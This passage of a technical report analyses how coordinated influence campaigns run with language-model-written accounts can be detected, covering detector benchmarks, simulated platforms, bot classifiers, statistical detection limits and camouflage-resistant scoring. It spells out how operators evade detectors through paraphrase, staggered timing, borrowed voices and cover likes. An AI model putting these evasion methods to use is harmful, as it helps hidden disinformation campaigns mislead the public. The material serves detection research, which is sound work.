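| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
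| The same without a link, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two languages, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borrowed voices, spread out, wartime | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrased vague rumour, spread out | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
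| Vague rumour in borrowed voices, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Each of three detectors depends on one signal and fails without it. Matching identical text detects copied campaigns perfectly, but its AUC is between 0.36 and 0.53 for all the others. Matching shared links works just as well when the posts contain one, but is useless otherwise. The synchrony detector scores at least 0.95 when the channels post together and at most 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. An operator with a language model can remove all three signals with almost no effort. Some AUCs are below 0.5, probably because a few real channels copy one another and the campaign's channels don't.

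Lexical similarity degrades more gradually. Paraphrases of a story about an invented organisation must still include its name, which TF-IDF weights heavily because it is rare. The vague rumour contains no such name, and the AUC for its paraphrases falls to 0.74.

Semantic similarity had an AUC of 1.00 for all 18 configurations with four campaign posts a day, regardless of wording, timing, language or size. A simplified calculation shows why. If each campaign post matches exactly one post by every other member, two channels have four matches for every 14 posts. Their tie has a strength of 4/14, or 0.29, and five such ties give each channel a score of 1.4. In a week of real data without any campaign, the median channel scored 0.14, and 90% of channels scored 0.44 or less.

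With one campaign post a day, the tie is 1/11 and the score falls to 0.45, no higher than the scores of the most similar real channels, such as aggregators that relay the same news agencies.

The experiment may make semantic similarity look more effective than it is. The invented channels wrote their ordinary posts about the same headlines, most of them from Russian state outlets, so those posts may also match one another more often than a real campaign's would. But the effect can't be large, because the campaigns with one post a day didn't stand out.

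### A high AUC and a useless review list

AUC stands for "area under the curve". To draw the curve, an analyst lowers the threshold for flagging a channel step by step and plots the share of campaign channels caught against the share of ordinary channels flagged by mistake. The area therefore reflects the whole ranking, including the many channels near the bottom that nobody would review.

Suppose there are 195 real channels and ten campaign channels. Twelve of the real channels score above all ten campaign channels, and the other 183 score below all ten. The AUC is high, at 183/195, or 0.94, but an analyst who reviews the ten highest-scoring channels will find no campaign channels.

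The results for the quieter paraphrased campaign were similar, with an AUC of 0.94 and an average of one campaign channel among the ten most suspicious. For the campaign in borrowed voices, the AUC was 0.87, and an analyst would have to review about three such lists of ten to find one campaign channel.

A longer list helps when the population is small. In the example, the analyst would find all ten campaign channels by reviewing 22. But if the AUC were still 0.94 on a site with 20,000 ordinary accounts, about 1,200 of them would rank above the average campaign account. Even an AUC that rounds to 1.00 could be as low as 0.995, which would put 100 ordinary accounts above the average campaign account.

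For the campaign in borrowed voices, Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that lowering the threshold until it catches 80% of the campaign also flags 16.6% of the real channels. That is about four real channels for every one from the campaign. Channels with some political perspectives are flagged much more often than others.

### A simulated platform where everyone looked coordinated

The researchers also planted campaigns on a simulated version of Telegram. They built 100 simulated channels, each from three months of a real channel's posts, and used the same language model to run the channels and write the campaigns. Every simulated hour, the model read recent messages for each active channel and decided what that channel would write and forward. To bring news into the simulation, the researchers added real posts from 20 state-affiliated channels at their original times.

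No detector worked in the simulated runs. The semantic detector had identified all ten channels of the paraphrased campaign in the real data, but its AUC was 0.61 and 0.58 in two simulated runs. Across the six runs with a campaign, the threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

Part of the cause was that the campaign's channels published 45.5 ordinary posts a day in the simulation instead of ten, which by the earlier calculation lowers their score from 1.4 to about 0.4. The scores of ordinary channels changed more. Their median rose from 0.14 in the real data to 6.1 in the simulation, so the typical simulated channel looked more coordinated than a campaign did in the real data. A score of 6.1 means that a channel's five strongest ties average 1.2, which is possible because one post can match several posts on another channel.

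Other comparisons had made the simulation look fairly realistic. In a three-month run of an earlier version, the daily number of posts about the conflict rose and fell with the real number (correlation 0.86). The simulated channels reacted to the outbreak of war without being told to, although their volume only doubled while the real volume rose more than tenfold. But 52% of the simulated channels' messages concerned the conflict, compared with 27% of the real ones. The simulated channels also overlapped more in what they forwarded. Of the posts forwarded at least once, 3.2% reached four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in the real data.

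A benchmark built entirely inside such a simulation could make a useful detector look worthless. Anyone using one should first measure how similar the ordinary accounts are to one another and compare the result with real data. The researchers also warn that real platforms could lose some of the variety that makes a campaign stand out, as more people write or rewrite their posts with language models. Some false alarms came from channels that repeated a campaign's story after it had persuaded them.

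The factor of 40 is not a forecast for real platforms, though. A single model wrote all the simulated channels' posts, and each channel remembered only a few example posts and the last six hours of its feed. Real users choose among several models, give them different instructions and still write many posts themselves.

### How much model-written accounts resemble one another

Evidence from outside the simulation supports a weaker version of its result. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. It measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings and used 0.8 as the threshold for convergence. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, so 0.8 seemed very high.

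That comparison was too easy. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But the original study collected no answers from people, who also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. This work therefore doesn't show whether the models are more alike than people are.

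The same problem affects semantic detectors. When a story breaks, news channels all cover it at once, and their posts will resemble one another even if the channels are unconnected. If a detector used posts on unrelated subjects as its baseline for similarity, nearly all of this coverage would look coordinated.

Moltbook, a site launched in January 2026 as an imitation of Reddit for AI agents, has a more varied population because thousands of people set up agents with different models and instructions. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five of its communities with their namesakes on Reddit. A program that guessed which community a text came from was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit, which suggests that the agents' communities are more alike than Reddit's.

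Most of this difference came from agents that posted in several communities. About a third of the agents did so, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. Among accounts that posted in only one community, accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2%, above Reddit's 73.5%.

Individual agents were also easier to recognise than people. A program that had to identify which of 50 authors wrote a text succeeded 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. Some agents had extreme styles, but most formed a tight cluster. A different program distinguished Moltbook texts from Reddit texts with 95.2% accuracy. Model-written accounts can therefore have a recognisable style in common and still differ from one another. Style helps an analyst connect a campaign's accounts only if those accounts resemble one another.

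*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) compared the words in pairs of different messages and found a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.041, with 0.20% of pairs above 0.5. Exact copies were common, but near-copies were rare. The paper infers that agents seldom paraphrase one another. Low word overlap isn't enough to show this, because two paraphrases can have few words in common, as the lexical detector's results on Telegram show.

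Agents may also grow more alike the longer they interact. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 32,000 agents and seven million posts on Chirper.ai, an X-like site whose users are all language models. Pairs from the same community were 1.22 times as similar as random pairs. Agents that followed one another were similar from the start and became much more so over a year. Their posts meanwhile drifted away from the personalities their creators had given them.

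If a campaign's accounts behaved the same way, their invented personalities would fade and the accounts would become easier to link to each other. But the data end in May 2024, newer models may keep to a role for longer, and a campaign's accounts don't have to talk to one another.

### Recognising one account at a time

If model-written accounts have recognisable traits, an analyst could try to identify them individually. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that combines an account's profile, the sequence of its actions and the output of two detectors of AI-written text. They tested it on two English-language datasets. It correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in Fox8-23, which contains 1,140 bots found on Twitter and 1,140 people, and 97.50% in BotSim-24, which contains 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 people.

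Most of that accuracy came from the profiles, which include the account's name, description, creation date and follower count.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| Scores for AI-written text only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

Using profile information alone worked as well as the full classifier on one dataset and better on the other. In Fox8-23, the human accounts came from older collections than the bots, so an account's creation date might indicate which collection it came from rather than whether a person or a bot runs it. On the simulated bots, using the sequence of actions was little better than chance.

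That sequence also omits which post an account reposted or answered, the information an analyst of preferences most needs. It records only whether each action was an original post, a repost or a reply, so two accounts with opposite tastes and the same routine would have identical sequences.

Even 98.46% accuracy is less impressive on a site where few accounts are bots. On Fox8-23, the classifier caught 225 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged four of 228 people. At those rates, on a site with 9,900 people and 100 bots, it would flag about 99 bots and 174 people. The LLM-operated accounts it flags also may not belong to a campaign.

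### Agents that promote one another

A campaign's agents also share a goal, which could make them more alike than the agents on Moltbook or Chirper.ai. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Half of the ordinary agents supported the candidate's side and half opposed it.

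The researchers compared three conditions and ran each one three times, with 50 rounds per run. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a plan.

In the table, a campaign agent is linked to another when it comments on or re-shares the other's posts. Density is the share of possible links that exist, clustering measures how often an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other, and reciprocity is the share of links that run in both directions.

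| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | not applicable |
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | not reported |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Similarity of re-shares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

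Even when agents didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts. Each agent had nine teammates among the other 49 agents, so choosing at random would have given about 18%. The shared goal was enough to make the agents choose one another's posts.

Knowing their teammates' names increased the agents' coordination about as much as joint planning did. Orlando and colleagues conclude that a campaign may not need a central plan, which would leave investigators with fewer orders or discussions to uncover. Imitation can partly replace planning. One agent, for example, explained a repost by writing that the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates".

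Two details weaken this conclusion. According to the paper's main text, the agents received no guidelines for coordination, but its appendix describes the prompt for the second condition as containing "explicit instructions for coordination", so the names alone may not explain the increase. Ten agents also have only 90 possible links, and about 80 already existed in the second condition, so planning could add only about 10 more.

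The last row of the table matters most for a preference graph. It measures how similar two agents' re-shared posts were, using cosine similarity on TF-IDF weights. Campaign agents scored about three times as high as ordinary ones. Some of that gap may come from the comparison group, because supporters and opponents of a candidate have little reason to re-share the same posts. The paper doesn't report a comparison with supporters alone, which would show how much similarity remains after allowing for shared taste. The researchers also didn't ask the agents to hide their coordination.

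### From posts and re-shares to likes

These experiments measured what accounts wrote and shared, not what they liked, so applying the results to a graph of likes requires an inference. The re-sharing results support that inference best, because a re-share, like a like, is a choice of someone else's content. The Telegram results are harder to apply because the invented channels published their own posts and did not endorse one another's, so a graph of likes or reposts would have contained no trace of the plan. However, accounts that all like the same post cannot hide that shared choice by changing the wording of what they write.

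The closest evidence about tastes comes from a study of AI assistants. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed and asked which one to recommend. They did this 50 times for each of 1,000 users and compared the model's choices with random picks from the same pairs. The model slightly favoured popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations when it knew nothing about the user and by 0.08 when it had a description of the user's age, gender, interests and character. If the scores follow a bell curve, an analyst could use the 0.21 difference to tell the model's choices from the random ones about 56% of the time.

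The tendency was much stronger when the model chose from a catalogue. In a second experiment, 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and the model then picked the same number. Without information about the person, the model's picks were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than the person's own. With a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, they were 0.74 standard deviations less popular. The popularity of the picks therefore depended more on the instructions than on any fixed preference in the model. A campaign that gave all its accounts the same bare instructions might produce very similar likes, but giving each account a detailed personality might prevent this.

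Accounts with very similar likes may still be only weakly linked in the graph if the items they share are popular, because TF-IDF and Newman's weight discount popular items. If a model steered accounts towards the same bestsellers, they would look like Ida and Jon, who had only front-page stories in common.

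## How small and faint a campaign can be and still be found

A campaign of a few dozen strongly linked accounts may stand out, as may a weakly linked campaign with enough accounts. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* calculates how detectability depends on the size of the campaign, the strength of its links and the number of other accounts.

### A block of raised scores

The scores for all pairs of accounts on a site can be arranged in a table with a row and a column for each account. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average zero for independent accounts. If k of the n accounts are coordinated, their scores with one another average μ, the campaign's signal strength. Listing those k accounts first would put the raised scores in a k-by-k block in one corner, but the analyst doesn't know which accounts they are, so the raised scores are scattered among the noise. Deciding whether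 such a block exists is the planted-submatrix problem in statistics.

The signals are usually too faint to show in any one pair of accounts. The median p-value is 0.5 for independent pairs. For coordinated pairs, under the distribution that Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä assume, it is 0.36 when μ is 0.47 and 0.12 when μ is 2.04. When μ is 2.04, about 270 of the 1,225 pairs in a campaign of 50 accounts would have a p-value below 0.01, but so would about 500,000 independent pairs on a site with 10,000 accounts.

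### Three tests for a hidden block

Exhaustive search adds up the scores within every possible group of k accounts and keeps the highest total. On the site with 10,000 accounts, a campaign of 50 has an average total of 1,225μ. One random group of 50 rarely gets further from zero than 100, but the number of possible groups has 136 digits, and the luckiest of them could reach about 806. The campaign therefore stands out when μ exceeds 806/1,225, or 0.66. The general formula is

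μ_scan = 2√(ln(n/k)/(k − 1))

No computer could check that many groups. A much quicker test adds up all the scores in the table without looking for a group. The site has about 50 million pairs, and the standard deviation of their total is about 7,071. A campaign of 50 would need a μ of 5.77 to raise the total by that much, but a campaign of 200 has 19,900 pairs and needs only 0.36. In general,

μ_sum = √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

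The other quick test uses the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the scores support the numbers that the spectral method gives to accounts. Noise alone produces an eigenvalue of about 2√n, which is 200 here. A campaign contributes μ(k − 1), but this raises the largest eigenvalue only if it exceeds √n, or 100. Fifty accounts with a μ of 3 contribute 147 and raise the eigenvalue to about 215. With a μ of 2 they contribute 98, and it stays at about 200. The boundary is therefore

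μ_spec = √n / (k − 1)

### Impossible, hard and easy campaigns

Detection is easy when μ is high enough for at least one of the quick tests. It is impossible below a boundary that is approximately the smaller of two values:

μ_IT = min{√(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)), √2 n/k²}

Anything in between is hard. The table gives the boundaries for 10,000 accounts.

| Campaign size | Impossible below | Exhaustive search works above | Eigenvalue works above | Sum works above | Easy from |
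|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.04 | 5.77 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Larger campaigns can be found from fainter signals because the number of coordinated pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts, while the noise from the rest of the site stays the same. A campaign of 200 accounts has four times as many accounts as a campaign of 50 but 16 times as many pairs, so the sum test needs a sixteenth of the signal. The eigenvalue test needs a quarter, because each account has about four times as many partners. On a site of this size, the hard regime disappears for campaigns above about 300 accounts.

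Campaigns are also harder to detect on larger sites. Among a million accounts, a campaign of 50 is impossible to detect when μ is below about 0.64, which is not much higher than before, but it becomes easy to detect only when μ reaches 20.4. Among 1,000 accounts, it becomes easy at 0.58. An analyst can therefore gain a lot by narrowing the search, for example to accounts that discussed one election, as long as the smaller group still includes the campaign's accounts and the analyst doesn't use the scores to choose it.

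A very small campaign can be detected only if every pair of its accounts gives strong evidence of coordination. With 100 random versions of the data, a pair that shares one item can score at most 3.62. So if every pair shared only one item, the eigenvalue test could detect a campaign only if it had at least 29 coordinated accounts among 10,000. A group of 18, the number of identical voters on Balatarin, would need a μ of 5.9 to be detected.

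"Impossible" and "easy" are stronger words than the mathematics supports. Below the impossible boundary, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a campaign add up to at least 0.34 for every test. Guessing gives 1, so a test could still be somewhat useful. At the sum boundary, the campaign raises the total by one standard deviation, and a cutoff halfway between the totals expected with and without a campaign would give a 31% chance of each error. The formulas are approximations for large sites. In the 199 cases from real campaigns, the exact impossible boundary was between 0.54 and 1.10 times the value from the formula.

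### What depends on the planted clique hypothesis

Within the model, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä prove that each test works above its boundary as the site grows, and that no test is reliable below the impossible boundary. Between the impossible boundary and the boundary for exhaustive search, 0.47 and 0.66 for a campaign of 50, nobody has proved detection possible or impossible.

For larger campaigns, whether an undiscovered fast test could find the hard ones depends on the planted clique hypothesis. Suppose every pair among n = 10,000 people flips a coin to decide whether to be friends, and someone then makes all the members of a secret group friends with one another. A search with unlimited time fails only when the group is smaller than the order of log n, according to *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (2013). But every known fast algorithm, meaning one whose running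 time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, needs a group of roughly √n people, or 100 here. The hypothesis is that no fast algorithm can do substantially better.

*Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) describes how to connect this detection problem to others. If a fast procedure can turn a friendship graph into a score table so that a secret group becomes a block of raised scores, then a fast test for the block would also reveal the group. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä adapt an existing proof of this kind to their table. The proof covers campaigns of at least √n accounts whose signals are far below the sum boundary, so it supports the existence of a hard regime for a campaign of 200 but doesn't establish that the regime's upper limit is exactly 0.36.

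There is good evidence for the planted clique hypothesis. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists several families of algorithms for which researchers have found limits, and Ghosal, Hair and colleagues rely on a stronger version of the hypothesis to build an encryption scheme in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026). But the evidence doesn't cover every possible algorithm. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a different assumption about hard problems, the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had relied on since 1999 (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The planted clique hypothesis has not been disproved, but an analyst should take "hard" to mean hard for current methods.

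For a campaign of 50 among 10,000, the hypothesis hardly helps, because the proof then applies only to signals of order 1/ln n, about 0.11, which are already impossible to detect. So "hard" here means only that the sum and eigenvalue tests fail, and another fast test may succeed. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) shows that for small groups, looking for unusually high individual scores works at a μ of order 1 when the noise follows a bell curve. It also gives evidence, but not a proof, that no fast test can do much better.

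The same idea works in the coordination model. The highest of 50 million independent scores would be about 17. The highest score in a campaign of 50 would typically exceed that once μ reached about 1.5, well below the supposed easy boundary of 2.04. But this test depends on extremely small p-values, where the null model is least reliable, which is why Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä cap scores at 20. Two friends who share everything could also trigger a false alarm.

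### Detecting a campaign without finding its accounts

For a campaign of 200 with a μ between 0.36 and 0.50, the sum test works but the eigenvalue test doesn't. The analyst would have reason to suspect a campaign but couldn't list its accounts, because the sum doesn't show where the extra score came from. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies the same gap between detection and recovery for hidden groups in graphs, and places it at groups much larger than √n but much smaller than the whole population. *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Planted Problems and Submatrix Localization* (Chen and Xu, 2014) examines recovery when there can be many hidden groups. Simple counting identified the members only in the easiest regime, and weaker signals required more computation.

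The sum test is also too fragile to use on a real site. Under the account-activity null model, pairs of ordinary accounts typically scored 0.005 instead of zero. Across 50 million pairs, this excess would raise the total by 35 standard deviations, far more than the campaign would. Under the item-virality model, the typical score was −0.002, which would lower the total by 14 standard deviations and could hide a campaign.

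The eigenvalue test tolerates small errors better. An excess of 0.005 spread evenly over all pairs contributes an eigenvalue of about 50, below the 100 needed to show. But the typical excess of 0.021 under the uniform-account model contributes 210, more than the 126 from a campaign of 50 accounts with that model's average μ of 2.57. If analysts have to give up the sum test, detection becomes easy at a μ of 0.50 instead of 0.36 for a campaign of 200 accounts, and at 0.10 instead of 0.014 for one of 1,000.

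### Real communities do not form one even block

The model includes only one group with raised scores, while a real site has many. Suppose 1,000 football supporters have an average score of 0.3 with one another because the null model doesn't account for their shared taste. They contribute 300 to the eigenvalue, twice as much as a campaign of 50 with a μ of 3. The spectral method would then find the supporters, which fits the earlier result that the densest group usually wasn't the campaign.

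A campaign may also consist of several groups. If 200 accounts work in four teams of 50 that don't coordinate with each other, the number of coordinated pairs falls from 19,900 to 4,900, and detection becomes easy only at a μ of 1.44 rather than 0.36. Choi and colleagues analyse the general case. Each additional group of the same size makes the sum test more sensitive but does little to help an exhaustive search for one group.

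Members of a campaign also don't have to coordinate equally with one another. Choi and colleagues study rings in which each member is linked only to those nearby, a pattern that could describe accounts working in overlapping shifts. If each of 200 accounts coordinates with only 20 others, there are 2,000 coordinated pairs, and the sum test needs a μ of 3.5 within those pairs.

Uneven coordination can also make detection easier. If a few pairs have very high scores and the rest have none, the average may fall in the impossible regime even though the strong pairs are easy to spot. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä therefore trust an "easy" result under a wide range of score distributions, but warn that a test using the actual distribution may detect a campaign classified as hard or impossible to detect.

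The scores are not independent either, since an account that is online at busy times can raise a whole row of the table. This makes large totals more common by chance than the boundaries reflect. But most pairs on a real site share no item, so they go untested and score zero, which reduces the noise. The quick tests can then detect fainter signals than the formulas suggest, although untested pairs within the campaign also lower its μ. Cover activity may lower μ further, without changing the boundaries.

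### What combining several kinds of action adds

An analyst who measures the same accounts through likes, reposts, links and hashtags has four tables. If the campaign has the same μ in each, adding the tables gives the campaign's pairs an average score of 4μ. The noise grows only by a factor of √4, or 2, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined table therefore behaves like a single table with a signal of 2μ. With M kinds of action, the signal is √M times as strong, so every boundary falls to 1/√M of its former value.

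A campaign of 200 accounts with a μ of 0.19 is below the impossible boundary in each of the four tables, but combining the tables raises its signal to 0.38, which puts it in the easy regime.

With seven kinds of action, every boundary should have fallen by a factor of 2.65, but the real campaigns gained less because two accounts can be tested only on a kind of action in which they share an item. In the median campaign, the average pair could be tested on only 1.34 of the seven. Even with equal signals, measuring a pair 1.34 times instead of once improves the result by a factor of only about 1.16.

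Different parts of a campaign also used different actions. Suppose 100 accounts push a hashtag and another 100 push a link. Adding the two tables combines their noise without strengthening either group's signal. The eigenvalue test then needs a μ of 1.43 to find the groups, compared with 1.01 in the separate tables.

Of the 26 campaigns, all those that were easy to detect by combining evidence from different kinds of action were already easy to detect from at least one kind alone. But combining the evidence made the result depend less on the choice of null model. The four null models agreed on the regime for 65% of the campaigns when the evidence was combined, but in only 22% of the cases with a single kind of action.

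An analyst can also apply a threshold when combining tables, instead of only adding them together. *Super-resolution community detection for layer-aggregated multilayer networks* (2016) finds that this can reveal communities that are otherwise too small to detect. The analyst could, for example, keep only pairs of accounts that match in at least two kinds of action. This would suit a campaign whose accounts repeat the same pattern everywhere, but it would discard the separate hashtag and link teams.

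### When watching for longer helps

Tracking accounts over several time windows can add evidence, just as tracking several kinds of action can. *Linking Through Time* (2024) shows that when communities' members never change, the smallest detectable difference between the number of links inside and outside communities falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of independent snapshots. In the coordination model, a campaign of 50 accounts with a weekly μ of 0.7 would reach the easy boundary of 2.04 after nine weeks if each week brought new, independent evidence.

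Adding up weekly scores helps less when the campaign's accounts change. If the operator replaced a tenth of the accounts every week, only 43% of the original accounts and about 18% of the original pairs would remain in the ninth week. The nine-week total would then include many pairs that no longer exist.

Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, calculated how much evidence survives such changes. In their model, all communities are the same size, and the links in each snapshot are new. From one snapshot to the next, a user stays in the same community with probability η and otherwise picks one at random. An algorithm that uses the whole history can do better than chance when

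cλ² > (1 − η²)/(1 + η²)

Here c is the average number of links per user, and λ measures how strongly users favour their own community, from 0 for no preference to 1 for no links outside it. With two communities and 16 links per user, users with no preference would average eight links inside their own community.

| Probability of staying (η) | cλ² must exceed | Average links inside the community, out of 16, must exceed |
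|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 |

A history of snapshots reveals no more than a single snapshot if users switch at random every time, but it eventually reveals even the slightest preference if they never switch. The result in the last row requires unlimited snapshots, and the benefit is modest at an η of 0.5.

Ghasemian and colleagues devised two algorithms that reach this threshold. One passes estimates of community membership between linked users and between each user's past and future, and the other is a faster spectral method. On simulated networks with 512 users and 40 snapshots, both succeeded nearly down to the predicted threshold, but the researchers gave them the true values of η and λ. The researchers conjecture, but don't prove, that no algorithm can go lower. The formula describes equal-sized communities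 that together include every user, so it doesn't provide a cutoff for a campaign of 50 accounts among 10,000.

An analyst would have to estimate η, which *Community detection in sparse time-evolving graphs with a dynamical Bethe-Hessian* (2020) calls a delicate step for its fast algorithm. The paper adds that η and the strength of the communities probably change over time, which makes the idea of a fixed threshold less clear. A campaign that replaces its accounts after a takedown would cause this problem.

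Links that last can reveal a group. In *Random graph models for dynamic networks* (2016), links within groups were more likely to survive from one snapshot to the next than links between groups. An algorithm could use this difference to identify the groups even when their members had no more links with one another than with anyone else, but it needed many snapshots to estimate the survival rates well enough. Someone looking for a campaign this way would check whether the same pairs keep matching, as well as how many pairs match each week.

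Repeated observation therefore helps most when the same accounts stay active, they coordinate steadily, and each window contains new choices. But a longer record does not separate coordination from shared taste. Football supporters also keep choosing the same articles, so nine weeks of data would triple the strength of their signal too, unless the null model already accounted for their tastes.

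## What imitation of varied tastes hides, and what it costs

The detection boundaries assume a given signal strength, but a campaign's operators can weaken the signal by giving their accounts varied, human-like tastes. Each account then appears to follow football or baking as well as whatever the campaign promotes. How well this hides the campaign depends on what the analyst measures. To do it, the operators must use some likes on content that doesn't help the campaign, run more accounts or accept reduced reach.

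### What cover does to each measure of similarity

Suppose two campaign accounts like the same ten articles and each also likes m unrelated ones, with no overlap between the two sets. They have liked 10 + 2m different articles between them, so their Jaccard similarity is

10/(10 + 2m)

The table compares this with other measures for a hypothetical site of 10,000 users, where each campaign article has 50 likes, all from the campaign, and each unrelated article has 1,000.

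| Unrelated likes per account (m) | Share of likes that help the campaign | Jaccard | Cosine on TF-IDF | Newman | Shared articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 40 | 20% | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 10 |

Liking many unrelated articles as cover defeats Jaccard similarity. Cosine similarity on TF-IDF weights falls more slowly because the unrelated articles are popular and so carry little weight. It would fall faster if they were less popular. The number of shared articles and Newman's weight stay the same, because neither depends on what else the accounts like.

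Imitating varied tastes takes many extra likes. If 50 accounts each use 40 unrelated likes as cover, they have to produce 2,000 unrelated likes to deliver 500 likes that help the campaign.

Ten shared articles are weaker evidence when the accounts like many articles, though. On a site with 1,000 equally popular articles, two independent users who each like 20 have about a one in eight trillion chance of sharing ten or more. If they each like 50, the chance is about one in 11,000. If they each like 100, they share ten on average.

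Even then, random cover doesn't hide the pair completely, because the cover also overlaps. Two accounts that each pick 90 of the other 990 articles at random will have about eight of those in common. They therefore share about 18 articles instead of ten, and independent users with 100 likes each share that many only about 0.7% of the time.

That means little for one pair among 50 million, but every pair in the campaign has a similar surplus. Such a surplus scores about 4.0 on the scale of −ln(p) − 1, above the 2.04 at which a campaign of 50 accounts among 10,000 becomes easy to detect. On this idealised site, accounts that use nine-tenths of their likes as cover would still stand out as a group. On a real site, the campaign would stand out less, because innocent users with the same interests also share more likes than chance predicts.

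An analyst therefore has to combine weak evidence from many partners. When Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by their single most suspicious link, the AUC was 0.64 for the Ecuadorian campaign and 0.55 for the Emirati one. Their main ranking, which combines all of an account's links, raised the AUC to 0.93 and 0.88. The combined ranking did worse on one Iranian campaign. The study did not test deliberate cover.

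### Scores that cover cannot lower

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, proved which scores resist cover. They were looking for fake reviews and paid followers, which appear as a group of users and items with unusually many links between them. They score a group by its density:

score = total weight of the links inside the group / number of users and items in the group

When campaign accounts like unrelated items as cover, they only add links to items outside the group. These extra links cannot lower the group's score if a link's weight depends on how popular the item is. If the weight depends instead on how active the account is, each unrelated like makes the account's other likes count for less.

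If 50 accounts all like the same ten articles, they form a group of 60 accounts and articles with 500 links. Hooi and colleagues recommend giving each link to an item a weight of 1/ln(n + 5), where n is the item's number of links. The group's score, which is its total link weight divided by 60, is then 2.08 whether or not the accounts add unrelated likes as cover. If each link instead weighed one divided by the account's number of likes, the score would be 0.83 without cover and 0.17 with 40 unrelated likes per account.

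Other detectors from the same period were also built to withstand cover. *BadLink* (2018) scores pairs of users by how unusual their similarities are, and cover never lowers an account's own score. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) connects similar items instead of users, then clusters them with a method designed to tolerate the stray links that cover creates.

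FRAUDAR searches for the highest-scoring group by starting with all users and items and repeatedly removing the one that contributes the least weight. It returns the highest-scoring set found along the way, and Hooi and colleagues proved that this set always scores at least half as much as the best possible set.

This guarantee limits hidden fraud. In one set of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fake accounts that reviewed between 100 and 1,000 products would escape detection only if they wrote fewer than 2% of the possible reviews, which is less than one fake review per product and too few to help much. But users in that data wrote only about one review each, so repeated overlap stands out far more than it would among people who like articles every day.

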